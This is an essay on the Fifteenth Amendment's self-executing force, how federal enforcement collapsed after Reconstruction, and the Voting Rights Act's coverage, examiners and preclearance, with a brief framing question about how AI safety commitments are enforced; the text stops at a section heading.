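# The Fifteenth Amendment, the Voting Rights Act and the enforcement of AI safety commitments

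## What does it mean for a constitutional right to be self-executing?

The Fifteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1870 during Reconstruction after the Civil War, bars racial discrimination in voting. Lawyers call it self-executing, meaning that courts can enforce it without any further statute. Yet it protected few Black voters in the South for most of a century, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which provided detailed rules and federal officials to enforce it. Legislators and companies now face a related choice about what, if anything, should enforce promises to make artificial intelligence safe.

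The Amendment has two sections. Section 1 provides that "the right of citizens of the United States to vote shall not ...". "Previous condition of servitude" means former enslavement. Section 2, the enforcement clause, provides that "the Congress shall have power to enforce this article by appropriate legislation."

Congress proposed the Fifteenth Amendment because earlier measures had not guaranteed Black suffrage nationwide. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, left the matter almost entirely to the states, and northern states were about as unwilling as southern ones to grant Black suffrage, according to the chapter *Fifteenth Amendment* in the official annotated Constitution. Congress had extended the vote by statute in the District of Columbia and the territories, and had made Black suffrage a condition of readmission for the seceded states. After Ulysses S. Grant won the presidency,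 the outgoing Congress took up a constitutional guarantee. Some members opposed any guarantee, while others wanted universal male suffrage, with an end to educational and property tests. Congress passed a narrow version that banned racial qualifications but left the states free to set any others.

### How an amendment deletes a word

The standard account of self-execution comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Guinn v. United States* (1915). Chief Justice Edward White conceded that, strictly speaking, the Fifteenth Amendment gives nobody the vote. States keep their power to decide who votes, but they cannot use it to discriminate by race. This prohibition applied to discriminatory laws "without legislative action", however, and removing a discriminatory clause can give people the vote. White's example was a state constitution that gave the vote to all white male citizens. On ratification "the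 word white disappeared", and Black men could vote under the remaining grant to all male citizens, without a new statute or a change to the state's text.

The amendment executes itself by striking words from state law, so its effect depends on what remains. The state still grants the vote. A literacy test that doesn't mention race contains no word to strike, and in the same opinion White treated such a test, taken alone, as a lawful use of state power outside the Court's supervision.

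The clause at issue in the case was harder than the textbook example because it did not mention race. Oklahoma had amended its constitution to require that voters be able to read and write any section of it, a test that did not mention race either. The "grandfather clause" excused anyone who had the right to vote on or before January 1, 1866, anyone who lived in a foreign nation at that time, and the descendants of both. Solicitor General John W. Davis, arguing for the federal government, said that the date revealed the clause's purpose. If Oklahoma had picked 1871, he argued, the older voting laws to which the clause referred would already have lost the word "white", and the exemption would have been innocent. Chief Justice White likewise found no reason for choosing a date before the Amendment except to bring back what the Amendment had abolished. He reasoned that the prohibition would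 be worthless if a state could escape it through "mere forms of expression", so the clause had been void from the beginning. The Court struck down the literacy test too, but only because Oklahoma's own text ordered that the exempted people should never have to take it.

White was building on older cases, including the U.S. Supreme Court's 1881 decision in *Neal v. Delaware*, where the word the Amendment removed actually appeared in the law. Delaware's 1831 constitution limited the vote to free white male citizens, and the state had never changed the wording. Its jury statute drew jurors from qualified voters. William Neal, a Black man facing trial for rape, then a capital crime, argued that Delaware law therefore still kept Black men off juries, and he asked to have his case moved to a federal court. The state, rather than Neal, argued that the Amendment was self-executing. Its attorney general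 called "white" a dead letter, and its chief justice wrote that judges should read the constitution as if the word had never been there. The Supreme Court agreed that the Amendment had removed the racial restriction on voting, and with it the restriction on jury service, so Neal had no right to a federal trial on that ground.

He won on another ground. Delaware had more than 26,000 Black residents in 1880, in a population of under 150,000. Its law had been free of the word "white" for a decade, but its officials had never summoned a Black citizen as a juror. The state's chief justice attributed this to the supposed unfitness of Black men. The Supreme Court refused to presume that they were unfit and reversed the conviction under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The justices also complained that more explicit statutes from Congress might have spared them the difficulties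 of the case, but "much has been left by the legislative department to mere judicial construction".

Striking words from a constitution also does not prevent violence. A federal court in Georgia had convicted Jasper Yarbrough and seven other men of a conspiracy in which they beat Berry Saunders, a Black citizen, over his vote in a congressional election. They asked the U.S. Supreme Court to free them, arguing that Congress had no power to pass the criminal statutes used to prosecute them. In *Ex parte Yarbrough* (1884), the Court refused. Justice Samuel Miller accepted that the Amendment could sometimes be the immediate source of a right to vote, and gave the deleted word "white" as his example. He then wrote that the exercise of the right "should be kept free and pure by congressional enactments whenever that is necessary". His main ground, which was wider than the Fifteenth Amendment, was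 that a national government must be able to protect the elections on which it depends. Still, he saw no conflict between the right taking effect by itself and Congress possibly having to protect it.

### Force, remedy and enforcement

"Self-executing" is an unfortunate term because it suggests that the right will enforce itself. It conflates three questions: whether the right has legal force, whether a person whose right is violated can get a remedy, and whether anyone actually enforces it.

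It is settled that Section 1 of the Fifteenth Amendment has legal force without a statute. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), which upheld the main provisions of the Voting Rights Act, Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that Section 1 "has always been treated as self-executing", and he listed eleven decisions in support, starting with *Neal*. South Carolina argued that because courts could apply the Amendment directly, Congress should do no more than forbid discrimination in general terms and leave the remedies to judges. Warren rejected this argument. He read the enforcement clause as making Congress "chiefly responsible for implementing the rights" in Section 1, so the judges' power to act without a statute was not exclusive.

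A self-executing right does not necessarily entitle its holder to sue. Texas had built a highway barrier that held back stormwater and, in two storms, flooded the property of Richard DeVillier and more than 120 others. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires government to pay for property it takes, and the owners argued that because the clause is self-executing, it entitled them to sue by itself. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously replied that constitutional rights do not typically come with "a built-in cause of action", meaning an entitlement to bring a claim. People usually invoke such rights defensively, as William Neal did when he challenged his indictment, or sue under a statute that authorizes such suits. The best known of these statutes, Section 1983, dates from Reconstruction.

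The Court never decided whether the Takings Clause is an exception, because Texas law already gave the owners a way to sue. The legal scholars Mahoney and Collins, writing about the case, call that question long unresolved. They use "self-executing" there in a second sense, to mean that a clause implies a private right to sue. White's reasoning about the disappearing word establishes only that a clause can be self-executing in the first sense, meaning that it has legal force without further legislation.

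Even people who reach a court may not get a remedy. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), some 6,000 Black citizens asked for an order putting them on the voting rolls. The Supreme Court refused, although the Amendment was as self-executing then as it was in 1915. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes said an order would do them no good unless judges also supervised the voting, which the Court was not prepared to do. The *Fifteenth Amendment* chapter recounts that he suggested they apply to Congress or the President.

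The situation had changed by 1915 because somebody had brought a prosecution. *Guinn* was a federal criminal case against two Oklahoma election officers, Guinn and Beal, for refusing to let Black citizens vote in 1910, not a lawsuit by the voters who had been turned away. The officers were charged under Section 5508 of the Revised Statutes, the same law that had sent Yarbrough to prison. It prohibited conspiring to injure or intimidate citizens in the exercise of their federal rights, with penalties of up to ten years' imprisonment and a $5,000 fine. The trial judge also read the jury Section 2004, a federal law that entitled qualified citizens to vote without distinction of race. Both laws survived from Reconstruction legislation that Congress had since largely repealed.

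Even the leading case on self-execution relied on Congress. The Amendment by itself voided the grandfather clause, but putting two officials on trial for applying the clause took a criminal statute and federal prosecutors willing to use it. Prosecution also had limits. The judge told the jurors that they could not convict officers who had sincerely misunderstood who was entitled to vote. The Supreme Court did not rule until June 1915, nearly five years after the election, and punishing the officers could not give anyone back a lost vote.

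### A clause the Court left to Congress

Courts have not treated all Reconstruction clauses alike. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment bars from office people who swore an oath to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. In December 2023 Colorado's highest court held that Section 3 needed no implementing statute, applied it to Donald Trump over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, and ordered state officials to leave him off the presidential primary ballot. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024). It held that states may use Section 3 to disqualify people from state office, but that Congress, not the states, is responsible for enforcing it against federal officeholders and candidates.

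Much of the opinion is about federalism, particularly the chaos that would follow if each state could decide who may run for President. But the majority also reasoned that Section 3 works by imposing a severe penalty on particular people "rather than by granting rights to all", so somebody has to establish, with evidence and a procedure, whom it covers. The Fourteenth Amendment's enforcement clause lets Congress decide how. The majority quoted Senator Lyman Trumbull, who complained in 1869 that hundreds of men were holding office in violation of Section 3 and that the Constitution provided no means of enforcing it. Congress responded in 1870 with a law that authorized federal attorneys to sue for their removal, and later repealed it.

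Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Colorado could not do this, but objected to nearly everything the majority had added about Congress. They wrote that all the Reconstruction Amendments "are self-executing". They also pointed out that Section 3 requires a two-thirds vote of each house to lift a disqualification, which is hard to understand if a simple majority could get the same result by never passing an enforcement law. The majority has no good answer to this strong textual point. Justice Amy Coney Barrett would have left open whether Section 3 can be enforced only through federal legislation.

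None of this affects the Fifteenth Amendment, whose direct force no justice questioned. But the majority is right about a practical difference. A judge can strike the word "white" from a constitution just by reading the text, while deciding whether a particular person has broken a rule requires facts, a procedure and someone responsible for establishing those facts.

An AI safety commitment is an undertaking by a developer or a government to limit severe risks from AI. It may be voluntary, like a company's published promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or binding, like a statutory duty to run the same tests. Does such a commitment have legal force, does it provide a remedy for people harmed by a breach, and does anyone actually enforce it?

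## Why did the Fifteenth Amendment fail to protect Black voters for most of a century?

Congress passed its first statute to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment within four months of ratification in 1870, and a few weeks later it created a department of lawyers to apply it. The Amendment therefore had specific rules and officials behind it almost from the start, and for about three years they worked in a good part of the South. People often describe the whole period from 1870 to 1965 as one of neglect, but that is wrong about these early years. The question is how this enforcement broke down and why nobody rebuilt it for so long.

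### Prosecutors against the Klan

The Enforcement Act of 1870 restated the Amendment and added penalties for violating it. According to the text reprinted in Teaching American History's *The Enforcement Acts*, an offender owed $500 to the voter he had wronged, and also faced a fine of at least $500, between a month and a year in prison, or both. Section 5 applied to private citizens, including employers who threatened to fire a man for voting and landlords who threatened to evict him. Congress passed two more acts in 1871. One set up federal election supervisors in places with more than 20,000 people, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. The other targeted the Ku Klux Klan, the white terrorist movement that was attacking Black voters and their Republican allies, and created the right to sue that is now Section 1983.

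Enforcing statutes like these requires lawyers. In June 1870 Congress founded the Department of Justice, which put the federal government's scattered attorneys under the Attorney General. Jed Shugerman has argued that this was a cost-cutting reform that hurt Reconstruction because it ended the hiring of outside lawyers, who made up about a third of the government's legal staff. Spaulding (2026), in *Reconstruction Enforcement and the Founding of the Department of Justice*, answers that members of Congress discussed southern enforcement when they debated the bill and let the Attorney General commission extra lawyers. Congress then added $1 million to the department's $2 million budget in 1871 and $1.2 million in 1872. The outside lawyers had cost a little over $800,000 in five years, so it is hard to see the department's founding as a retreat.

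Cases under the Enforcement Acts rose from 43 in 1870 to 271 in 1871. On average, prosecutors won convictions less often than they did for other federal crimes, but committed prosecutors with receptive local judges did very well. In northern Mississippi, prosecutors won cases, but the judge's standard sentence of a $25 fine and a bond to keep the peace deterred few people.

South Carolina had too many Klan suspects to try them all. Attorney General Amos Akerman told Congress that a court there had needed more than a month to try five men, and that 400 more were under indictment. He instructed prosecutors to concentrate on ringleaders and the worst crimes, and to let marginal members go if they confessed. The trials had a high conviction rate and stopped the violence, according to the Federal Judicial Center, although the judges rejected the broad reading of the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments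 that prosecutors wanted. By 1872 guilty pleas were rising and some prosecutors believed they had nearly destroyed the Klan.

The government then retreated from enforcement. Congress refused to provide more money at the end of 1872, but Spaulding gives more weight to a change of heart by President Grant and Akerman's successor, George Williams. In June 1873 Williams ordered an end to arrests under the Enforcement Acts unless he approved them, and offered clemency to offenders. One official could curtail enforcement because Congress had put all the government's lawyers under the Attorney General. Representative Horace Maynard had seen this danger during the 1870 debate, when he reminded the House of a President who had threatened to replace his Attorney General if he could not find law for a policy.

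Yet the yearly figures do not show a sudden halt in 1873. *Supreme Court Cases* (2023), a teaching resource on the state of Michigan's website, lists the historian Xi Wang's counts of federal voting-rights prosecutions in the South: 206 in 1871, 603 in 1872, 1,148 in 1873, 890 in 1874, 216 in 1875 and 108 in 1876. Some of the 1873 cases must predate Williams's order, but the 890 prosecutions in 1874 were far more than a token effort. The steepest fall came in 1875, after a judge had ruled on the worst massacre of the period.

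### A missing phrase

In April 1873, after a disputed election for governor, a white force attacked Black Republicans who were holding the courthouse in Colfax, Louisiana. The attackers massacred at least 105 people who were surrendering, by the count in Pildes's *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000). A federal grand jury indicted 98 men, and prosecutors won convictions against three. In June 1874 Justice Joseph Bradley of the U.S. Supreme Court, who was hearing cases in Louisiana as justices then did, ruled that the charges were defective. His ruling left prosecutors elsewhere unsure whether their own indictments would stand. According to the Attorney General's annual reports, 49 percent of the southern cases concluded in the four years before the ruling ended in conviction, compared with 3.6 percent in the four years after it.

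The full Court agreed with Bradley in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876). The indictments had not alleged that the attackers acted because of their victims' race, so the voting charges failed. Other charges failed because the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, and the attackers were private citizens.

On the same day, the Court decided *United States v. Reese*, which began with a city election in Lexington, Kentucky, in 1873. William Garner, a Black man, had tried to pay the poll tax that the state required of voters, but the tax collector refused his money because of his race. Under Section 3 of the 1870 Act, if an official wrongfully kept a voter from meeting a requirement, the voter's offer to meet it counted as meeting it. Garner went to the polls with a sworn statement of what had happened, but two election inspectors, Hiram Reese and Matthew Foushee, still turned him away. Chief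 Justice Morrison Waite's majority threw out the charges. It held that Sections 3 and 4, which made such refusals a crime, covered any wrongful refusal of a vote, while the Amendment let Congress punish only refusals based on race.

This was a poor reading of the statute. *Enforcing the Fifteenth Amendment* (Katz, 2015) points out that Section 1 named race explicitly and the later sections referred back to it with the word "aforesaid". No one disputed that Reese and Foushee had turned Garner away because he was Black. Congress had written the law to protect Black voters, but it failed because two sections did not mention race. Within twenty years, state laws that kept Black people from voting would survive because they did not mention race either.

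Neither decision denied that Congress could enforce the Amendment, and a small change in drafting would have cured the problem in *Reese*. Tracy (2025) even argues that, after *Cruikshank*, the right to vote in national elections was the easiest right for federal prosecutors to enforce. But Congress did not redraft the law. Democrats had won the House in 1874, and northern support for intervention was fading. I therefore think that although the courts did more to defeat the prosecutions, politics was the main reason nobody repaired the law.

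### From weak enforcement to none

Black men lost the vote gradually. About two-thirds of them voted in the presidential election of 1880, and half still voted in important southern governors' races in the 1890s. Goldman, a historian who studied the Justice Department's voting work between 1877 and 1893, calls disfranchisement after 1877 "neither immediate nor inevitable". The department's prosecutions recovered to between 107 and 201 a year from 1881 to 1885, then fell to eight in 1886 and two in 1887 under Grover Cleveland, the first Democratic President since the Civil War.

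The House of Representatives had its own means of enforcement, because the Constitution makes it the judge of its members' elections. Between 1869 and 1900 it set aside more than 30 southern election results over fraud, violence or intimidation that had kept Black voters away, and sometimes seated the candidate who had officially lost. In 1884 the Supreme Court also upheld the convictions in *Yarbrough* and practically invited Congress to do more.

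Republicans tried once to revive the Enforcement Acts. After they won the elections of 1888, Representative Henry Cabot Lodge introduced a bill to do so and to expand federal supervision of elections. The House passed it in 1890, but other priorities divided its Republican supporters in the Senate, where it failed by a single vote in January 1891. Democrats soon controlled Congress and the presidency, and a House committee proposed that "every trace of the reconstruction measures be wiped from the statute books". In 1894 Congress repealed most of the acts' voting provisions.

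In *James v. Bowman* (1903), the Supreme Court struck down the section on bribery and threats because it applied to private citizens, taking a much narrower view of congressional power than it had in *Yarbrough*. Congress repealed nearly all the remaining sections in 1909 and 1911, after the southern states had rewritten their constitutions.

### Tests that did not mention race

Between 1890 and 1908, starting in Mississippi and ending in Georgia, every former Confederate state either held a constitutional convention or put suffrage restrictions to a popular vote. The organizers hardly hid their purpose. The president of Alabama's 1901 convention said the aim was "to establish white supremacy in this State", within the limits of the federal Constitution. Because the Constitution prohibited denying the vote explicitly by race, the conventions chose requirements that would exclude Black voters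 without mentioning race.

Most of the new constitutions relied on literacy tests. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* that in 1890 more than two-thirds of Black adults in the states that adopted these tests could not read or write, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. The states had helped create this gap, because most slave states had made it a crime before the Civil War to teach Black people to read. Even a test that asked every applicant to read the same passage would have excluded far more Black applicants than white ones.

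The literacy test would also have excluded many poor white men, so the conventions added ways around it. Some states used grandfather clauses like Oklahoma's, and some exempted property owners. An "understanding" clause let a man who could not read register if he could explain a section of the state constitution to the registrar's satisfaction. Senator Ben Tillman recommended this clause to South Carolina's convention in 1895, saying, "There is no particle of fraud or illegality in it." He told the delegates that the official would just be showing partiality, or perhaps discriminating.

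Seventy years later, the tests still worked the way Tillman had joked they would. A Louisiana registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as a white applicant's interpretation of the state constitution. In Panola County, Mississippi, the registrar asked Black applicants to interpret a provision on the interest rate of the Chickasaw School Fund, and the registrar of Forrest County rejected six Black applicants with college degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. Some states required "good character", which officials could define however they wanted. Others required a registered voter to vouch for each new applicant, which was nearly impossible for Black applicants where almost no Black people were registered.

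The white primary kept Black voters out of the election in which the Democratic Party picked its candidates. Because Democrats won almost everything in the South, that election usually decided who took office. Texas law explicitly barred Black voters from the primary until the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1927. The state then left the exclusion to the party, on the theory that a private club may choose its members, and the Court did not finally reject that arrangement until 1944. In Fort Bend County, an all-white organization called the Jaybird Association held its own vote before the official primary until the Court stopped it in 1953. Mississippi limited its primaries to voters who agreed with the party's principles, which included opposition to federal laws against lynching.

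These rules were hard to challenge because they contained no discriminatory wording for a judge to strike out. A challenger had to prove that a registrar gave one man an easy passage and the next man a hard one, which meant finding witnesses, comparing cases and collecting forms that the registrar kept. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), a Black defendant challenged the state's voting rules because they also determined who could sit on juries. The Supreme Court judged the rules by their text and found no proof of discrimination in practice. Pildes reports that the politicians behind the rules still feared that someone would return with the proof.

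Black voter registration collapsed. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896, 5,320 in 1900 and 730 in 1910. (Its official totals before the change were probably inflated, but nobody doubts the steep decline.) Mississippi's number fell from 189,884 before its convention to 8,615 two years after it. In Alabama about 181,000 Black men were eligible to vote in 1900, but only about 3,000 got onto the rolls under the new constitution. Many poor white men lost the vote too, which suited the wealthy Democrats who had organized most of the conventions.

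### The man who brought the proof

Jackson Giles, the janitor of the federal courthouse in Montgomery, Alabama, had voted in the city from 1871 to 1901. Booker T. Washington, the most influential Black leader of the time, publicly advised accommodating segregation, but he secretly arranged and paid for Giles's case.

Until 1903, Alabama's constitution let a man register for life if he was a veteran or a veteran's descendant, or if the registrars judged him to be of good character and to understand the duties of citizenship. After that, new applicants had to pass the full set of tests. Giles alleged that the registrars had put white men on the permanent list and arbitrarily refused Black men, and that the whole system was a fraud on the federal Constitution. He asked the court to order that he and thousands of others be registered.

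In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Justice Holmes assumed that these allegations were true and still refused relief, for two reasons. First, he asked, if the registration system was a fraud, "how can we make the court a party to the unlawful scheme" by adding another name to its lists? By this reasoning, a voter's claim gets weaker as the fraud gets bigger. Pildes calls it the most disingenuous legal analysis in the Court's reports, and I can't think of a good defense of it. The Court could have declared the discriminatory parts of the system void, as it did with Oklahoma's grandfather clause twelve years later.

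Holmes also argued that an order would be useless in practice without judges to supervise the voting. If most white people in Alabama were determined to keep Black people from voting, he wrote, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them".

Justices David Brewer, John Marshall Harlan and Henry Brown dissented. Brewer thought that a qualified citizen whom officials refused to register because of his race had an ordinary legal claim that a court could decide. Harlan believed that the court papers failed to show the $2,000 stake then required for federal jurisdiction, but that Giles would otherwise have deserved relief on the facts alleged.

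Holmes's practical argument is harder to dismiss. When Black southerners finally registered in large numbers after 1965, federal officials had gone into southern counties to register them, which is roughly the supervision Holmes had in mind. The legal historian Michael Klarman doubts that a ruling for Giles would have changed much. But Holmes was too confident about white opinion. Alabama's voters had approved the new constitution with just 57 percent, and the combined vote in 54 of the 66 counties was against it. It passed because 12 late-reporting counties with large Black populations backed it by 36,224 votes to 5,471. Some of those counties recorded three times as many votes in favor as they had eligible white men, so officials had almost certainly counted votes in the names of Black men who never cast them. A Supreme Court ruling against the state might have mattered in a place that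 divided, or in North Carolina, where a coalition of Black and white voters had recently controlled the legislature.

Giles sued again, this time for damages, which Holmes had hinted might be available. Alabama's supreme court used Holmes's logic to rule against Giles. It said that if the registration system was void, the registrars had no power to register Giles and so had taken nothing from him, and if the system was valid, they were immune. The U.S. Supreme Court let that decision stand in *Giles v. Teasley* (1904). One month later, the House heard Alexander Dantzler's challenge to a South Carolina election. Dantzler argued that the state's new constitution had unlawfully disfranchised thousands of Black voters. A House committee declined to decide the question and said that any such voter could take his case to court, if necessary to the Supreme Court.

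### Oklahoma tries again

In *Guinn*, the Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause in 1915, but the state replaced it in less than a year. A 1916 law automatically registered everyone who had voted in the 1914 general election, when the clause was still in use. All other qualified citizens had to register between April 30 and May 11, 1916, with a short extension for people who were ill or away. Anyone who missed the deadline lost the vote permanently. The law did not mention race or ancestry, but it preserved the voter list that the grandfather clause had produced.

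I. W. Lane, a Black man who had been qualified to vote in 1916, tried to register in 1934. The registrar refused, and Lane sued the county's election officials for $5,000 under the statute now known as Section 1983. In *Lane v. Wilson* (1939) the Supreme Court ruled for him. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Amendment "nullifies sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination", including burdensome procedures that leave the formal right to vote intact. He distinguished *Giles* because the plaintiff in that case had sought a court order rather than damages.

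That is about as good a statement of law as a voter could hope for, but it came 23 years after the legislature passed the replacement. *Lane* also did nothing to stop a state from writing a third version. Striking down a device does not prevent the next one when the people who wrote it remain in power and face no penalty for trying again.

### Winning in court, county by county

The Court's later decisions helped somewhat. Katz notes that Black registration climbed slowly after the white-primary cases, particularly in cities. Congress had passed no civil rights law since 1875, but from 1957 it tried to speed up registration by letting the federal government bring the lawsuits.

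The Civil Rights Act of 1957 let the Attorney General ask courts for orders against racial interference with voting, and led to a Civil Rights Division in the Justice Department. The 1960 Act let the Attorney General inspect local voting records, allowed suits against states themselves and let courts register voters where discrimination was systematic. The 1964 Act sped up voting cases and banned some of the tactics officials used in federal elections. In principle, these acts solved several of Giles's problems. A voter no longer had to pay for the lawsuit, the registrar could no longer hide the forms, and judges could offer a remedy.

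The government's lawyers won almost everything. By the time of *Katzenbach*, courts had found discriminatory use of voting tests in all eight Alabama cases that had reached a final judgment, all nine in Louisiana and all nine in Mississippi. Registration barely moved, according to the Attorney General's estimates, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted:

| State | Black adults registered, earlier year | Black adults registered, later year |
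|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 14.2% (1958) | 19.4% (1964) |
| Louisiana | 31.7% (1956) | 31.8% (1965) |
| Mississippi | 4.4% (1954) | 6.4% (1964) |

White registration was roughly 50 percentage points higher, or more, in each state. (The opinion as first issued put Alabama's starting figure at 10.2 percent. Later printings, such as the one in Oregon State University's *Voting Rights*, have 14.2.)

One reason was that preparing a single lawsuit could take 6,000 hours of combing through registration records, about three years of full-time work for one person. Local officials then had many ways to delay the case. When they lost, some defied the court order and others closed the registration office, so no one new could register and the rolls kept their white majority.

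States also changed the rules again when courts intervened. In Forrest County, where the registrar had rejected the college graduates, a federal appeals court ordered registrars to give Black applicants the same help white applicants had received and to overlook the same minor errors. Mississippi's legislature promptly required every applicant to complete the form without help or errors. It also added a good-morals test and a procedure that let the public challenge applicants. The new rules applied to everyone, but they mainly burdened Black residents because white residents were already registered.

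The Justice Department litigated for four years in Dallas County, Alabama, whose county seat is Selma, and courts twice found widespread discrimination there. In that time, the number of registered Black voters rose from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age. At that rate, registering the rest would have taken more than 250 years.

### Why winning was not enough

Better judges would have fixed only part of this. Evasion, meaning the unequal use of a neutral test, can be stopped only by having someone in the registrar's office to observe it or by abolishing the test. Substitution, meaning the replacement of one rule with another, benefits the state as long as each new rule takes effect at once and a court reviews it years later, even if the state eventually loses the case. Voters bore the legal costs and went without the vote while their cases ran. The laws of 1957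 to 1964 shifted the legal costs to the government, but voters still had to wait. Remedies were also limited. Giles got none, Lane could get money for himself, and the orders of the 1960s often covered one county at a time.

Congress had the power to deal with each of these but lacked the will, partly because the new constitutions had removed the voters with the most reason to elect a different Congress. The southern members elected by the remaining voters then helped block even modest measures, such as a ban on poll taxes in federal elections. Holmes had told Giles to seek help from the political branches, but without a vote Giles had very little influence over them.

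Black southerners eventually pressured Congress by other means. In early 1965 they marched in Selma, and television viewers across the country saw how local authorities responded. President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a new voting law. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that "Four years is too long" after reviewing the Dallas County litigation.

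## What did the Voting Rights Act add, and how much did it change?

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act by 328 votes to 74 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and President Johnson signed it on August 6, 1965. Section 2 prohibited every state and locality from using a voting rule to deny or abridge the right to vote "on account of race or color". That did little more than repeat the Fifteenth Amendment, and on its own it would probably have achieved about as much as the amendment had. The important additions were remedies that applied to the places with the worst records and took effect without anyone first winning a lawsuit.

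### Which places came under the strict rules

The coverage formula in Section 4(b) applied to places that had a "test or device" for voters on November 1, 1964, and where fewer than half of voting-age residents were registered that day or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election. "Test or device" meant a literacy or understanding test, an educational requirement, a good-character requirement, or a rule that registered voters vouch for applicants. The formula covered whole states, or single counties where the state did not qualify. The Attorney General decided whether a place had a test, the Director of the Census decided whether it fell below 50 percent, and no court could review either finding.

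The day after the signing, the formula covered Alabama, Alaska, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia, along with 26 counties in North Carolina and one in Arizona. Over the next eight months the government added 14 more counties in North Carolina, three in Arizona, and one each in Hawaii and Idaho.

Like the southern tests, the formula did not mention race, so the government no longer had to prove that a particular registrar had discriminated. Congress had chosen the criteria to fit places it already had in mind. Federal courts had repeatedly found discrimination in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, and there was patchier evidence from Georgia, South Carolina and much of North Carolina. All these places used tests and had low turnout in 1964. The formula also happened to cover Alaska and to leave out Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had no literacy tests.

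### Getting people onto the rolls

Section 4(a) suspended every test and device in covered places. This dealt with evasion, because registrars no longer had a test to apply unequally. Congress could have ordered registrars to apply the tests fairly, but white people who could not read were already on the rolls, so a fair test from 1965 onward would have kept out only new applicants, most of them Black. Congress could also have made everyone register again, but it thought this too harsh on white people who had voted all their adult lives.

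While Congress was still debating the Voting Rights Act, Mississippi repealed the laws that let illiterate voters get help at the polls, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' report *The Voting Rights Act* (1975). Federal courts later required states to give these voters effective help.

Suspending tests would not stop a registrar from closing his office, so Congress also provided for federal examiners. The Attorney General could send them to a covered county if 20 residents made credible written complaints of discrimination, or if he judged that the Fifteenth Amendment required it. An examiner checked whether applicants met the state's remaining requirements, such as age and residence, and listed those who qualified. Local officials had to add the listed names to the rolls, and anyone listed could vote in elections held at least 45 days later. Anyone challenging a name had to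 do so within ten days and provide sworn statements from two people with personal knowledge of the facts. The voter could keep voting until the challenge was resolved, whereas Jackson Giles had spent years in court without getting onto the rolls.

State courts in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi ordered local officials not to register the people on the federal lists. Federal courts voided those orders.

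Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach used examiners cautiously. Time's *Civil Rights Trigger of Hope* reported that he at first sent them to only two of Mississippi's 82 counties, citing some signs of compliance in the state, and that Martin Luther King Jr. objected that such restraint could defeat much of the Act's purpose. By March 1966 examiners were working in 19 Mississippi counties, but in the Act's first ten years they served in only 60 counties across the South.

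Wherever examiners were assigned, the government could also send observers to watch people vote and officials count the ballots. Observers could not correct problems themselves, but they reported them to Justice Department lawyers, who spoke to the local officials and could sue if that failed. The Reverend Linton Spears, a Black candidate for county commissioner in Choctaw County, Alabama, complained that white officials had harassed Black voters in the May 1966 primary, when no observers were present. Observers attended the runoff four weeks later, and he reported "not much abuse". In Humphreys County, Mississippi, 30 observers watched at least 634 voters receive help in 1971, and a judge later relied on their notes when he ordered better assistance for people who could not read. Some Black voters, however, mistook the observers for local officials, because most of the observers were white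 and none wore a badge.

Other sections dealt with gaps in the older criminal laws. The Act set penalties of up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine for interfering with the rights it protected, and it prohibited intimidation by private citizens as well as officials. Voters in counties with federal examiners could complain within 48 hours of the polls closing. A federal court could then order officials to count their ballots before the result became final. Congress also told the Attorney General to challenge poll taxes in court. The Twenty-Fourth Amendment had already banned them in federal elections in 1964, and the Supreme Court struck them down in state elections in 1966.

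### One county's rule change

All this would have achieved much less if states could have kept writing new rules, as Oklahoma did in 1916 and Mississippi did in the 1960s. Section 5 therefore required preclearance, which meant that a covered place needed federal approval before enforcing any voting rule that differed from those in force on November 1, 1964.

A Mississippi county might have a board of five supervisors, each elected by one district, with Black voters making up 40 percent of the county's electorate and a majority in two districts. If the board switched to countywide elections for all five seats, every Black resident could still register and vote, but the white majority could win every seat if people voted along racial lines. Mississippi's legislature let counties make this switch in 1966. In *Allen v. State Board of Elections* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that such a change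 needed preclearance, and that Congress had meant to cover changes that altered election law "in even a minor way".

The board has adopted its new rule but can't enforce it yet. The county must first show that the change has neither the purpose nor the effect of denying or abridging the vote because of race. It can sue for approval before three federal judges in Washington, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, or send the change to the Attorney General, who has 60 days to object. Almost everyone chose the Attorney General, and by early 1975 only one change had gone directly to court.

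The county sends the text of the rule and any evidence in its favor, and the 60 days begin once the Justice Department has the information it needs. The department also invites public comments. If the Attorney General doesn't object, the county can hold its countywide election, though residents may still sue over the rule afterward. If he does object, the county can keep its districts, submit a revised plan, or ask the judges in Washington to approve the rule. If the county ignores the requirement, the department or a private citizen can ask a court to stop it.

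The old rule stays in force throughout this process, so the county needs a decision more urgently than the voters do. Under Oklahoma's 1916 law, the voters had to wait for a decision.

Preclearance could not improve rules that were already in place. A county that had always elected its whole board countywide could continue to do so, because it had no change to submit. In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Section 5 blocked only changes that left minority voters worse off than before, which lawyers call retrogression. The Attorney General had objected to two plans for New Orleans city council districts, and a lower court in Washington ruled against the city in 1974. The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the city's latest plan had one district in which most registered voters were Black, while the old plan had none.

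### How a place could get out

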